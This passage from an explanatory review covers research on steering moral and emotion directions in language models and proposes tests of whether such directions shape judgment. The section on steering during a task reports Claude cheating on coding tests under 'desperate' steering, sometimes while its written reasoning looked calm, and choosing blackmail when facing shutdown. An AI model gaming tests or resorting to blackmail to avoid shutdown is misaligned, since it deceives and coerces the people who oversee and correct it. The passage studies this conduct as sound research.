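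Changing the form of the answer can test this. Liga and colleagues presented the two phrases in each pair as Option A and Option B, followed by "I choose Option". Since the answer is a letter, a component can't influence it just by making approving words more likely. The models chose the better phrase in about 90% of pairs. Ablating the ten attention heads removed 24% of the preference for the better phrase on moral pairs and 21% on other normative pairs, while ablating random heads removed 5% and 7%.

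The models differed widely around these medians. For moral pairs, the ten heads had a larger effect than every random set in only six of the 14 models, and for other normative pairs in seven. When the models had to complete "is morally", the heads had a larger effect than every random set on moral pairs in ten models. In two instruct models, ablation even strengthened the preference between the options.

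The researchers also asked which option contained a particular word, a question that requires no evaluation. On that question, the heads mattered about as little as random ones, with losses of 6 to 7% compared with 5 to 6% for random heads. So in some models, the heads help compare the acts and don't just help produce words such as "right". In the others, the choice may depend on different heads. The original search used evaluative words as answers, so it could have missed heads that matter only when the model chooses between letters.

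Steering may separate a model's judgments of single actions from its choices between two actions even more sharply. The general direction for good and bad raised the scores of both phrases in a pair, so a model steered along it could call mocking a child acceptable and still choose comforting the child over mocking them.

### What a verdict leaves out

A choice between two acts is still only a verdict. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. Models had to give verdicts in all but one of the papers, but justifications in only 33. Twenty-three papers tested whether a model could tell which facts were morally important, and only three tested whether it could recognise that it needed more information.

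Most of the scenarios also made the morally relevant facts obvious. A sentence about smothering a baby contains little besides those facts, whereas someone reading a long email exchange has to notice that a colleague is hiding a safety defect before they can judge it. By the survey's count, only one paper gave models raw information from which they had to extract the relevant facts.

Steering could affect any of these steps. It might make the model overlook the defect, give less weight to the danger, or choose a milder word at the end. With a one-sentence scenario and a one-word answer, all three would look the same. Justifications can help distinguish them, but they can also follow from the first words of the answer, as in the experiments that made models name "utilitarianism" before they gave their reasons.

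Snoswell and colleagues also distinguish understanding moral reasons from acting on them, and argue that current models understand much more than their behaviour shows. A changed verdict is therefore weak evidence about what the steered model would do, but it can be good evidence about what the model understands if the verdict is consistent across rewordings and responds to the relevant facts. Twenty-eight of the surveyed papers tested consistency.

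Written reasoning can also partly counteract steering. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied refusal in a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Steering changed the outcome less often when the researchers kept the reasoning that the model had written without steering than when they removed it. The study covered one model and did not test whether the written reasoning reflects the process that led to the refusal.

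Most experiments on moral directions read the verdict from the next word or a single rating, so they could overestimate how much steering would change a verdict the model reaches after reasoning. They could also underestimate it, because steering during the reasoning could lead the model to write arguments that reinforce the change. Researchers could compare the verdicts before and after the reasoning, and steer only during the reasoning or only during the final verdict.

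### Steering during a task

Some experiments measure what a steered model does instead of what it calls right or wrong. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examines directions in its model Claude that represent emotion concepts, such as desperation and calm. In one experiment, Claude worked on coding tasks that it could not complete honestly, but it could cheat by writing code that passed the tests and violated the real requirements. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Claude cheated more often when steered towards "desperate" and less often when steered towards "calm".

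According to the website Noqta, activity along the "desperate" direction rose after each failed attempt even without steering. This reduces the doubt about whether the model normally uses that direction, because it was active in the situation where it was supposed to matter. In another scenario, Claude faced being shut down and had the option of blackmail. It chose blackmail in 22% of runs without steering, and steering it towards "desperate" raised the rate.

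The researchers also measured which activities Claude preferred, using Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. Steering towards "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303. If Claude had chosen two activities equally often before steering, steering one towards "blissful" would make Claude choose it about 77% of the time, and steering it towards "hostile" would reduce that to about 15%.

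With stronger "desperate" steering, Claude sometimes cheated while its written reasoning seemed calm and methodical. Researchers who checked only for emotional language or expressed attitudes would have missed this change in conduct.

A change in a model's conduct doesn't establish that its moral judgment changed. People under pressure sometimes cheat while believing that cheating is wrong, and a model steered towards "desperate" might still condemn the same shortcut in someone else's code. Asking the steered model to judge the other person's shortcut would show whether its judgment had changed along with its conduct.

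### A test for both doubts

Suppose researchers have found a direction that seems to represent the wrongness of deception. To test whether the model uses it, they could write pairs of stories in which a seller either discloses or conceals a defect in a used car. They would first check that a story's position along the direction predicts the model's verdict without steering. They would then swap only that position between the two stories in each pair, which keeps it within its natural range. If the model uses the direction, the verdicts should move towards each other, but no further than when the researchers copy the whole hidden state.

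They would also need to trace the pathway, as Makelov and colleagues did for the names. If the model normally uses the direction, blocking the later components that respond to it should weaken both the effect of steering and the model's ordinary preference for the honest seller. If blocking them weakened only the effect of steering, steering would be working through a pathway that is normally inactive.

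To find out whether the direction concerns judgment, they would push the model towards accepting concealment and compare several measures:

| Measure | If the judgment changes | If only word choice changes | If only conduct changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the concealment acceptable | more often | more often | no change |
| Chooses the honest seller, A or B, as having acted better | less often | no change | no change |
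| Identifies which option contains a given word | no change | no change | no change |
| Conceals a defect when acting as the seller | perhaps more often | no change | more often |

The last row includes "perhaps" because a model may not act on its judgments. The push would also have to raise approval of concealment more than approval of disclosure and pass the usual comparison with random directions.

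In a final variation, the buyer already knows about the defect, so the seller's silence deceives nobody. Steering that makes deception seem more acceptable should then have little effect on the verdict, but steering that only favors the word "acceptable" should raise that word's probability as much as before.
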